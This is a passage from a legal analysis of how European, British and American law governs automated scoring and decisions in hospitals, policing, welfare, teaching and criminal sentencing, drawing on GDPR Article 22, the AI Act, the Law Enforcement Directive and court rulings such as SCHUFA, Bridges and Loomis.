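If a hospital's score does count as a solely automated decision, the hospital is in a harder legal position than the bank. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data, with ten exceptions, as *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* explains. Hospitals rely every day on the exception for diagnosis and treatment. But Article 22(4) allows solely automated decisions based on health data under only two of the ten, explicit consent and a law in the substantial public interest. A hospital may therefore have a legal basis for holding a patient's blood results but not for letting software alone make decisions from them.

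The Hamburg statement named consent and contract as two exceptions that still allow automated decisions. A contract alone is never enough when the decision is based on health data, so only consent remains of the two.

Under the GDPR, consent must be free and informed, and explicit consent requires an express statement. Van Kolfschooten doubts that patients can meet these requirements in practice, because they depend on the professionals who ask, they often have no choice if they want adequate treatment, and few could understand a tool that weighs thousands of variables. She also distinguishes this consent from informed consent to treatment. Health law requires a doctor to discuss the alternatives, but the GDPR gives nobody a right to treatment without AI, so a hospital might have nothing else to offer a patient who refuses the software.

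Consent is easier to get for some uses than for others. Researchers can ask people weeks ahead whether software may search their records for suitable trials, and refusing doesn't affect a patient's ordinary care. Patients on a ward could be asked on admission, though they may be frightened or confused. In an emergency department, some patients are unconscious and can't be asked, and a right to refuse would require staff to keep a second way of sorting patients ready at all times.

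Legislation is the more realistic basis for alerts and triage. National or EU law could authorise them in the substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. Van Kolfschooten wants courts to interpret Article 22 in the light of patients' rights, which she says would mean conditional rights and safeguards, without a blanket ban on automated decisions in medicine. The main obstacle is that the CJEU has confirmed that the article prohibits such decisions in principle. If judges found that a ward's alert was a decision, they could not simply attach conditions to it. Without valid consent or an adequate law, they would have to hold it unlawful, even if it saved lives. This gives courts a reason to find that the clinician made the decision.

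### No ruling yet on clinical AI

No European court or data protection authority appears to have published a decision that applies Article 22 to clinical AI. The closest decisions come from Italy, a year before the SCHUFA judgment. On 15 December 2022, Italy's data protection authority fined a north-eastern health authority, Azienda Universitaria Friuli Occidentale, €55,000, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties. The health authority had used algorithms and patients' data to identify people at risk of complications from Covid-19, so that it could arrange diagnosis and treatment in time. The regulator found that it had no valid legal basis for this profiling and had not assessed the impact on data protection. Enforcement Tracker lists the same fine on the same day for two other health authorities, Friuli Centrale and Giuliano Isontina.

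The Italian regulator relied on Article 9, on the duties of transparency and impact assessment, and on the Italian provision about using sensitive data in the public interest. It did not cite Article 22, so it could act without deciding whether a risk profile is a decision or how closely doctors followed it. This route is easier for a regulator, which may be one reason Article 22 has not been tested in medicine. The cases also show that scores meant to bring patients care still need a legal basis.

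A Dutch welfare case shows how a court can leave this question open. The case concerned SyRI, a government system that produced risk reports on people it linked to possible fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court held that submitting a risk report had a significant effect on the person but no legal effect. It declined to say whether the report was an automated decision under the GDPR, and instead treated the significant effect as a factor in deciding whether the legislation violated the right to private life. A court that doubted a hospital's scoring system could do the same.

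Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, has dealt with hospital tools through advice. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority worked with the hospital Ahus on a tool that predicts heart failure, and the project examined whether the tool might discriminate. The authority notes that conclusions from such projects are neither binding decisions nor prior approval. In *A Public AI Service for Health-Related Questions on Helsenorge*, Norway's health directorate (Helsedirektoratet) asks for a review of the legal limits on automation, including which answers to people's health questions software may give alone and which need human oversight.

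### The AI Act's two routes for medical AI

The AI Act can apply even when software did not make the decision, so it could protect patients where Article 22 does not. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device's class requires an assessment by an outside body. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare.

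The deterioration alert will usually become high-risk as a medical device. Triage software is listed in Annex III whether or not it is a device, so the two routes can overlap. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that some medical devices may fall under Annex III. Trial selection software may not be high-risk under either route, because searching records for research participants is arguably neither diagnosis nor treatment, and Annex III does not mention it. Trial selection is the one medical use that the Hamburg office singled out in 2023. If it has no oversight duties under the AI Act, Article 22 would matter more there than anywhere else in the hospital.

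The route affects when the duties begin, which is eight months later for devices than for listed uses. During the negotiations on the 2026 amendments, members of the European Parliament proposed widening the difference by moving the product laws, including those on medical devices, to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), by the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, argued for a single route through device law, with the AI requirements included in the rules that manufacturers already follow. The legislature moved only machinery, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports.

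The European Commission proposed a revision of medical device law in December 2025 that would also change how the AI Act applies to such devices, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*. Parliament is due to vote on it in December 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November.

Full compliance with the AI Act would not by itself take a hospital outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act's oversight duties concern choices by the provider and the deployer, while the CJEU looked at the whole process that led to the refused loan. *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that a decision can remain automated under the GDPR even if the organisation has trained its reviewers and made them aware of automation bias. For example, a hospital could appoint a competent nurse to oversee its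 triage software, as the Act requires, but its triage decisions could still count as automated because she has only forty seconds for each patient.

### Who can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person significantly in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

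The right in Article 86 covers only systems on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure. Van Kolfschooten writes that it excludes decisions made with AI medical devices, which is true of systems that are high-risk only because they are devices. But triage systems are on the list, and nothing in Article 86 excludes those that are also devices.

Two patients in one hospital may therefore have different rights. A woman who waited four hours because triage software put her in a low category can ask the hospital for an explanation. She has to prove only that the hospital based its decision on the software's output, not that the software had a determining role. If the hospital answers that the nurse confirmed the category without examining her, she also has useful evidence for a claim under Article 22. Another woman deteriorated unnoticed on a ward because her score in an alert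 system stayed low. If that system is high-risk only as a device, she has no right to an explanation under Article 86, although the harm may be greater. The Act's duty to tell people that a system is assisting in decisions about them is also limited to listed uses, so the ward may never have told her about the score.

Article 86 will probably have no practical effect for the triage patient before December 2027, because the amending law postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. If the hospital bought a model that was already on the market by then, the exemption for older systems may delay her right further.

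The second woman still has a patient's general rights to see her medical file and to be informed about her treatment. Van Kolfschooten regarded informed consent as a much stronger protection than the GDPR, partly because no court had clarified what explanation the GDPR requires. The CJEU clarified this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, six months after her article appeared. A patient whose case falls under Article 22 can now demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system applied to her data. Informed consent would not give the second woman that explanation, because it concerns treatment that doctors propose, and nobody proposed any to her. But to use the GDPR right, she must show that nobody came largely because of the score, and the hospital holds the records that could prove it.

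## Does European law hold the police to the same rules as lenders?

A man the police stop because of a risk score cannot rely on the GDPR article that helped the refused borrower in the SCHUFA case. Police work on crime falls under the Law Enforcement Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2016/680*, 2016), not the GDPR. The two laws can apply to the same data in turn. An airline that collects passengers' booking details follows the GDPR, and the police unit that receives and searches them follows the directive. The GDPR binds a bank directly, but the directive requires each member state to write matching national rules, so the man has to argue from his own country's version.

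### Article 11 beside Article 22

Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing", the same phrase as in Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers decisions that have an "adverse legal effect" on a person or significantly affect them, while Article 22 covers any legal effect, good or bad. The difference hardly matters for an arrest or a search, which are plainly adverse, but it could matter to a crime victim. If software closed her burglary case as unsolvable, she might be unable to show an adverse legal effect and would then have to show that the closure significantly affected her.

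The exceptions differ more. A lender can rely on contract or consent, but the police need a law that authorises the decision. According to the directive's preamble, people may not be able to refuse a police request freely. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation*, studied five member states for the campaign network EDRi, mostly in 2023 and 2024. They found that Greek law and Hamburg's police law still accept consent as a basis for processing data.

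The law that authorises a police decision must give the person at least the right to human intervention. The borrower's rights to state her view and contest the outcome appear only in the directive's non-binding preamble, along with a right to an explanation.

For sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, Article 11 requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person, which is less than the GDPR requires. Another article of the directive compensates for this by allowing the police to process sensitive data, including biometric data, only where strictly necessary. The CJEU applied that condition firmly in 2023, when it ruled that Bulgaria could not take fingerprints, photographs and DNA from everyone accused of an intentional offence, because the police must assess each case. But Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues report that the practice continued in May 2026. France's highest administrative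 court accepted face recognition on a police database of millions of images as strictly necessary because officers could not compare so many by hand. That reasoning could justify almost any automated search of a large database.

Unlike Article 22, Article 11 also prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. The ban covers ethnicity and religion but not sex or age, which the directive does not class as sensitive.

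The rules differ most on whether a person can learn the reasons for a decision. The directive's right of access lets a person learn why the police hold his data, what kinds they hold and who has received them. Unlike Article 15 of the GDPR, it does not mention the logic of automated decisions, so the directive has no obvious provision to which the ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could apply. The police can also restrict access to protect an investigation, and Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues found broader restrictions than the directive allows in all five countries.

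### Does the determining-role test reach a police flag?

German authorities say their data analysis systems only support and prepare human decisions. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, Article 11 has therefore had no noticeable effect on German law or practice in this area. They add that the determining-role test in the SCHUFA judgment may undermine the authorities' position.

One argument for carrying the test over is that the same legislature adopted the GDPR and the directive on the same day and used the same phrase in both. The CJEU already reads them together, and has used the directive's definition of a police authority to interpret the GDPR. The court's concern about circumvention also applies, because a police force could avoid Article 11 by having an officer approve every flag.

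In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court took its broad meaning of "decision" from the wording of the law, and the directive shares that wording. The police could still argue that the judgment doesn't carry over to them because it filled a gap in the borrower's right to an explanation, which the directive doesn't grant. This argument has some force, but the gap was only one of the Court's reasons. They could also argue that the score in SCHUFA passed between two companies, but this is weak because the Austrian jobseekers' case involved only one organisation.

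Losing the argument would have larger consequences for a police force than for a lender, because the police could not rely on consent or contract and would need a statute with safeguards. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues concluded that none of the five countries had a sufficiently detailed legal basis for large-scale police data analysis.

No judgment settles the question. The EDPB, the joint board of Europe's data protection authorities, noted a rise in court rulings on the directive and gave four CJEU judgments as examples (EDPB, 2026). These concern biometric and genetic data, police access to a phone, and complaints to regulators, and none concerns Article 11.

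Scholars disagree on how much Article 11 can achieve. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, a 2021 paper on automation in policing, reads it as requiring a reviewer who understands the output well enough to control it, which would rule out many opaque models. *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* is more pessimistic, arguing that police forces can easily sidestep the ban, that individuals are badly placed to prove it applies to them, and that the protection may be "more illusory than real". Applying the determining-role test would block the easiest way to avoid Article 11, but the man would still have to find out that a score existed.

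### Matches that a person must check

The CJEU had dealt with automatic reliance on a computer entry long before the SCHUFA case. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by a judge of the Court, traces this case law back to 2006. Spain had refused a visa or entry to two Algerian men married to Spaniards, solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in the Schengen database. The alerts gave no reasons. The Court held that Spain had to check for itself whether each man was a genuine and serious threat. Its adviser, Advocate General Kokott, had warned that adopting an alert automatically would delegate the decision to whoever issued it. Her reasoning is close to the Court's reasoning about the bank and the credit bureau in SCHUFA.

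In 2020 the Court ruled on French and Belgian laws that let the state analyse everyone's phone and internet records automatically. It allowed such analysis only for a limited time, during a serious threat to national security and with independent review. It also required a person to re-examine every positive result before the authorities acted against anyone.

The CJEU addresses this question most fully in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights association challenged the law under which airlines send passengers' booking data to a national police unit. Software compares the data with databases of wanted persons and with criteria that might indicate terrorism or serious crime. At least five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be wrong matches when a person reviewed the case.

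The Court did not strike the system down for this, because the system had also identified some dangerous passengers. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check. The unit must review each match individually, by non-automated means, and may forward a name only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion. Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and the unit must document its reviews. Where the reviewer's result differs from the software's, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's.

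These duties do not depend on the determining-role test. Reviewers who discard five matches in six are plainly not following the software, so a court applying SCHUFA might well find that the software did not play a determining role. A passenger still gets the review because the error rate makes it necessary, whereas in lending the duty arises only after someone has shown that the bank relies heavily on the score. The figure also shows that people can reject most of a machine's results when they work from records in an office and expect false alarms. It is weaker evidence of how an officer would act on the street with a suspect in front of him.

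The judgment restricts the software itself more than any credit ruling does. The passenger-data law requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this word excludes self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court also gave a second reason that does not depend on that word. If nobody can tell why a program produced a match, human review becomes pointless and the person may lose an effective remedy in court. A police force could argue that the ban based on "pre-determined" is limited to the passenger-data law, but the second reason would apply to any opaque police tool, including one that stopped learning after its initial training.

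The rules on explanations are only partly the same. The authorities must ensure that a passenger can understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that he can decide whether to sue, but they need not reveal the criteria before then. Once he sues, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is under threat. A borrower can demand an explanation before suing, but has no right to the bureau's formula.

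### The German ruling on searching police data

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared provisions in Hesse and Hamburg unconstitutional because they set too low a threshold for automated police data analysis. The provisions allowed the police to combine their separate databases and search for connections between people without requiring, for example, a danger that had already taken some concrete form.

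The constitutional right lets people control what happens to information about them, and the judges treated the analysis itself as an intrusion on that right. How serious the intrusion is depends on the amount and kind of data the police may combine and on what the software may do with it. A tool that searches for a named suspect's phone number intrudes less than one that generates new suspicions, and a self-learning system can intrude most. The police need stronger grounds to begin a more intrusive analysis.

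Having an officer make the final decision does not answer this objection, because the intrusion happens before any officer decides anything. The objection has no equivalent in credit law, where a bureau needs a legal basis for scoring a consumer but does not have to suspect her of anything first.

The ruling left room for new legislation. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, Hesse, Hamburg, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia have amended their police laws, and all but Hamburg use analysis platforms based on software from the American company Palantir. The researchers found little public information on how Hesse's platform works, and no German rules on possible discrimination by such systems.

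### Face recognition in the British courts

British judges considered similar questions under human rights and equality law. Live face recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist and alerts officers to a likely match. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged its use by South Wales Police, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of five grounds.

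The first was that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. The second was that its data protection impact assessment was deficient. The third, which has the widest reach, was a breach of the public sector equality duty. Under that duty, public authorities in Britain must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, but South Wales Police had never taken steps to satisfy itself that the software was not biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that an officer always compared the two images before anyone approached the person, and the lower court had accepted this as a safeguard.

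The Court of Appeal held that having people check individual matches could not discharge the equality duty, because the duty concerns what an authority must investigate and consider. The judges added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential, but the court held that this did not release the police force from a duty it could not delegate. The court did not find that the software was biased.

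This part of *Bridges* should carry over to hospitals more easily than to banks. A National Health Service trust has the same equality duty as a police force, so it could not answer a question about biased triage software just by saying that a nurse confirms each patient's category. A private lender does not have this duty, although the ordinary ban on discrimination still applies to it.

The High Court returned to face recognition on 21 April 2026, in a case against London's Metropolitan Police. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe how officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 after the system matched him with his brother, who was on a watchlist. The officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.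 According to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, the stop lasted more than 20 minutes, although he had shown several identity documents. The group's director, Silkie Carlo, was the other claimant.

The human check failed here in an unusual way, because the officers noticed the likely error and carried on. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues cite a 2019 study of the force's early trials that found a "presumption to intervene" once the system reported a match. Human review is little use as a safeguard if reviewers act on the software's output even when they doubt it.

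The force paid Thompson to settle his original claim and replaced its policy in September 2024, so the judges ruled only on the new policy. It allows live face recognition in crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place. William Page of Birmingham Law School writes on the legal blog Inforrm that the police find crime hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London, scoring each one on three years of crime data, and selecting the worst quarter in each police district. They also use their "operational experience", which the claimants called too subjective. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge, held that the policy as a whole left no room for arbitrary decisions, and dismissed the claim.

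The ruling is narrow. The judges did not decide whether the use of face recognition was disproportionate, because the claimants did not argue that it was. Nor did the claimants rely on the equality duty, the ground that had made *Bridges* important. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) notes that submissions raised concerns about ethnic minority communities, but not as a separate legal challenge. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon. These open questions affect many people, since the force scanned 4.2 million faces in one year, according to Big Brother Watch. Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and the government has promised to put a legal framework for the technology before Parliament.

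### Crime prediction and the second pair of eyes

The AI Act bans one police use of risk scores. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The ban has applied since February 2025, while the duties on high-risk systems have been postponed.

In data protection law (Articles 11 and 22), "solely" refers to whether a person took part in the decision, while in the AI Act it refers to what the prediction is based on. A score based only on a man's age, address and debts therefore does not become lawful when an officer approves it. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. They may also predict where burglaries are likely, because such a forecast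 is not about an individual.

Lenders face no similar ban, and SCHUFA may still score consumers by their resemblance to others if it meets the conditions of data protection law. The limit on police predictions is easier to avoid than it looks, however. The Act classes systems that assess the risk of offending "not solely" by profiling as high-risk rather than banning them. A developer could therefore add other information to a banned product and argue that it is now permitted. A court will have to decide how much the added information must contribute.

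The Act's requirement that two people check a remote biometric match seems to suit a case like Thompson's. But the check can be waived for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which cover the main public uses of the technology. Even without a waiver, it might not have helped Thompson had he been stopped in an EU country, because two competent reviewers can both mistake a man for his brother, and in London the officers' doubts did not end the stop. The Act also restricts live use by the police in public places, but in an emergency they can start without prior authorisation.

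### Britain's two versions of one reform

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote both the general rules on automated decisions and the separate rules for the police. Both drop the general ban that Britain inherited from the EU. An organisation may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it applies safeguards, and tighter limits remain only for sensitive data.

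A lender must tell the person about such a decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The police must provide the same safeguards, but may withhold all of them where that is necessary to avoid, for example, prejudicing an investigation or endangering public security. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

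The exchange has a sensible purpose, because telling a suspect that software has singled him out could warn him. He also gets a review without having to request one, which a borrower does not. But he does not know about the review, cannot give his side of the story, and cannot find out whether the reviewer examined anything. The timing is also loose, so the review may come too late to prevent a wrongful search.

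The police version covers only decisions with adverse effects. For sensitive data, it permits solely automated decisions if the person has explicitly consented or if a law requires or authorises them. Under the general version, a decision based on a contract or a law must also serve a substantial public interest. British law thus allows the police to rely on a person's consent, which the EU directive treats as suspect in that relationship, and sets a looser test for laws that authorise police decisions.

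### Where the police face stricter rules

Policing does not get uniformly more or less protection than lending. The comparison depends on the point at issue:

| Point | Lending | Policing | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a solely automated decision in the EU | Contract, consent or law | Law only | Policing |
| Human check on a result | If the score has a determining role, and then mostly on request | Every match in passenger data; unsettled for other tools | Policing, for passengers |
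| Threshold before analysis starts | None based on suspicion | Required in Germany for intrusive analysis | Policing |
| Prediction from a profile alone | Allowed under conditions | Banned for predicting crime | Policing |
| Explanation on request | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | No equivalent in the directive | Lending |
| Safeguards in the UK's 2025 Act | Notice, representations, human intervention, contest | The same, but the police can withhold them | Lending |

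The police face stricter limits than lenders on how they may use software, but the people affected have weaker means of finding out what the police did. For example, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues note that entries on law enforcement and migration in the Act's register of high-risk systems go into a part that the public cannot see.

This helps explain who brings the cases. The main credit rulings began with individuals who learned of a refusal or a score and wanted to know the reason. Associations and campaigners were behind several of the policing rulings, and they challenged a law or policy as a whole, as the Belgian association did over passenger data. Thompson could sue over his own stop because the cameras were in the open and officers told him about the match. Someone the police watch because of a hidden score would have to rely on a regulator or campaign group to discover the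 system first.

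## Do American due process rulings on welfare and teaching reach sentencing and policing?

American welfare offices, public schools, police forces and criminal courts all owe people due process, and judges count welfare benefits and many public jobs as property that it protects. Due process binds only public bodies, so it does not help someone scored by a private bank or hospital. In the leading cases on secret scores, criminal defendants got less protection than welfare claimants and teachers, even though a defendant's liberty is at stake.

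### A hearing first, or a balance of three factors

New York City used to stop a family's welfare payments first and offer a full hearing afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in 1970 with *Goldberg v. Kelly*. It ruled that recipients must get a hearing before their payments stop, with timely notice of detailed reasons and a chance to confront adverse witnesses and present their case in person. They may bring a lawyer, though the city need not supply one. The main reason for the ruling was the recipients' poverty. The Court agreed with the trial court that cutting off someone in "brutal need" without a prior hearing was unconscionable.

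In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man whose Social Security disability benefits officials had stopped asked for the same right, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused it. Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, officials decide most such cases on medical reports, and a claimant who won a later hearing received full back payment. This is the case that gave the *Mathews* balancing test its name, and the test's three factors are, in full:

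- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

*Goldberg* is still good law, and the balance can still favour a full hearing before a decision takes effect. The second factor, the risk of error, is easier to assess for software than for a caseworker, because an agency can run a program on past cases and count its errors.

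### Budgets in Idaho

An Idaho programme under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for home care for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor records what each person can do, and software turns the answers into a yearly budget. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and adjusted the total for her other answers in the same way. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, as Courthouse News Service reported it, the state cut some budgets by as much as 42 per cent without explanation.

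The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), examined how the state had made the tool. The state began with 3,512 records but could use only 733 because of errors and gaps. State staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little money, but they had never checked the actual figure. Staff had raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered by hand, but the state had since abolished that review.

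In its place, a manager could raise a budget only if a person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase nobody had defined. Applying the *Mathews* factors, the judge found that recipients had a substantial interest in their benefits, that vague standards made errors likely, and that written standards would cost something but could save money by shortening hearings. The judge therefore held that due process required the state to write them.

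The judge applied the same test to a confidential booklet that assessors used to score people's abilities. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and nobody could prove a scoring mistake at a hearing without the booklet. The publisher feared that copying would cost it sales. The judge weighed that loss but thought a court order restricting who could see the pages would prevent most of it.

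The judge also held that the tool's unreliability alone violated due process. He told the state to plan regular testing and to find a competent helper for each person before confirming a cut. The dispute resumed in 2023 when Idaho considered a replacement tool whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from reading the manual. The ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported that a judge in the same court called such a bar "antithetical to principles of due process".

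### Teachers in Houston

The Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the teachers' scores with software it kept secret from both the teachers and the district. From 2012 to 2014 the scores made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district added low scores to its list of reasons for not renewing a contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

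The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), relied mainly on an older case about air traffic controllers. Their employer had dismissed them after drug tests, and the laboratory had destroyed the samples. The appeals court held that due process entitled the controllers to a chance to have the samples tested independently. The Houston judge thought the teachers' position was worse in one respect. A second laboratory can retest a urine sample, but even the teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the teachers' scores.

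The scores also depended on one another. The district told teachers that it would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay to reanalyze the whole district, and that could change every other teacher's score. The judge concluded that no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

The district argued that the score was only one factor and that a hearing officer could disregard it. The judge did not believe that any hearing officer would, given the district's targets. He wrote that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the proper remedy was then "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

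The teachers also argued that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for dismissal. The judge rejected this because the Constitution allows a government to use blunt tools. He let only the claim about procedure go to trial, but the parties settled first, in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The teachers' union, the American Federation of Teachers, expected the settlement to end such dismissals in Houston because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standards. The ruling is therefore a persuasive precedent without a final judgment.

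### Medicaid notices in Tennessee

A more recent benefits case shows that the older rules also apply to eligibility software that makes no predictions. Tennessee introduced a computer system in 2019 to determine who qualifies for Medicaid, and people who lost their coverage sued the next year. In August 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee (2024) found that the state had violated the Due Process Clause, the Medicaid Act and disability law. According to the National Health Law Program's *AMC Case Explainer* (2024), written by lawyers on the plaintiffs' side, the violations concerned termination notices, hearing policies, and the state's failure to screen people properly for disability-related coverage, including through the new system.

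The court began its opinion in that case, *A.M.C. v. Smith*, by remarking that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get benefits the law gives them (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid*, 2024). The case adds little on secrecy, since the state's main faults were in what it told people and when it gave them hearings. The following month, the court clarified that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment*, 2024).

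### A secret score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a person's risk from one to ten by comparing them with a group of past offenders. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales.

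The same report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor relied on them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and the risk assessment, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Loomis received sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

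In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the developer kept its method secret, that he had a right to an individualized sentence, and that the tool should not take gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, even though he could not see how the tool weighted them.

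The Wisconsin Supreme Court did restrict later use of COMPAS scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and a judge who considers one must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report that contains a score must also include written warnings to the judge that the method is a trade secret, that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders, and that such tools need constant monitoring.

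These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score, but nobody in the courtroom can use them to tell whether a particular score is wrong. The court's distinction is also weak, because a judge may use the score as one factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and an offender judged unable to do so will usually go to prison.

### Why the teachers did better than Loomis

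The cases used different legal tests, but this explains less of the difference in their outcomes than one might expect. The Wisconsin judges applied earlier sentencing cases, which give a defendant the right to a sentence based on accurate information, rather than weighing the *Mathews* factors. That right could have helped Loomis, because he could not check the accuracy of his risk score. The Houston judge asked a very similar question about the teachers' scores and reached the opposite answer.

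A judge made the final decision about Loomis in open court, with reasons that a higher court could review. A school district's hearing officer is less independent, but the Houston ruling was based on the district's official targets, which made departures from the score unlikely, and not on who the hearing officers were. Wisconsin had no such targets, and its reports discouraged reliance on the score. The evidence that the score made no difference to Loomis came from the sentencing judge, who said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. He may have been right, but people are bad at judging how much a number influenced them, and nobody could test his statement.

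The other evidence in the file better explains the difference. In the air traffic controllers' case, the laboratory results were the only meaningful evidence of drug use. In Loomis's case, the judge also had his criminal record and the shooting charges, which Loomis had agreed the court could consider at sentencing. The Houston judge knew of the Wisconsin ruling and in a footnote called COMPAS a "non-determinative factor", which is close to the European Court of Justice's question of whether a score plays a determining role. If this is the distinction, a secret score is easiest to defend when it is used on people with long criminal records, because a court can nearly always point to other evidence.

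Loomis also had more to prove than the teachers. They challenged a policy and needed to show only a realistic threat to their jobs, and they had figures from the whole district to support this. Loomis challenged his own sentence, and Wisconsin law required him to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor. The judge denied that the score had made any difference. A class of defendants with records of how judges treated high and low scores might do better.

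None of this makes secrecy itself more acceptable at sentencing than in a school. The Idaho judge weighed the publisher's commercial interest against the harm of a score that can't be checked, and found a way to protect both sides. The Wisconsin court could have ordered disclosure under similar restrictions. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling binds only that state's courts.

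### Why the welfare test stops at the criminal trial

*Medina v. California* (1992) is an obstacle for a defendant's lawyer who cites *K.W. v. Armstrong*, whether or not the case involves software. Teofilo Medina, who was accused of murder, argued that California's rule requiring him to prove he was mentally unfit for trial failed the *Mathews* test. The U.S. Supreme Court held that *Mathews* was not the right test for state rules that are part of the criminal process. Such a rule is unconstitutional only if it offends a principle of justice so deeply rooted in tradition that it ranks as fundamental.

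The Court's reason was respect for the states, which have long experience of criminal procedure and the main responsibility for it. As a result, a claimant can win by showing that another safeguard would prevent many errors at little cost, but a defendant must meet a higher standard and show that the safeguard's absence violates a fundamental principle. There is no long tradition concerning risk scores for him to rely on, though he can still invoke older principles, such as the right to know and answer the evidence against him.

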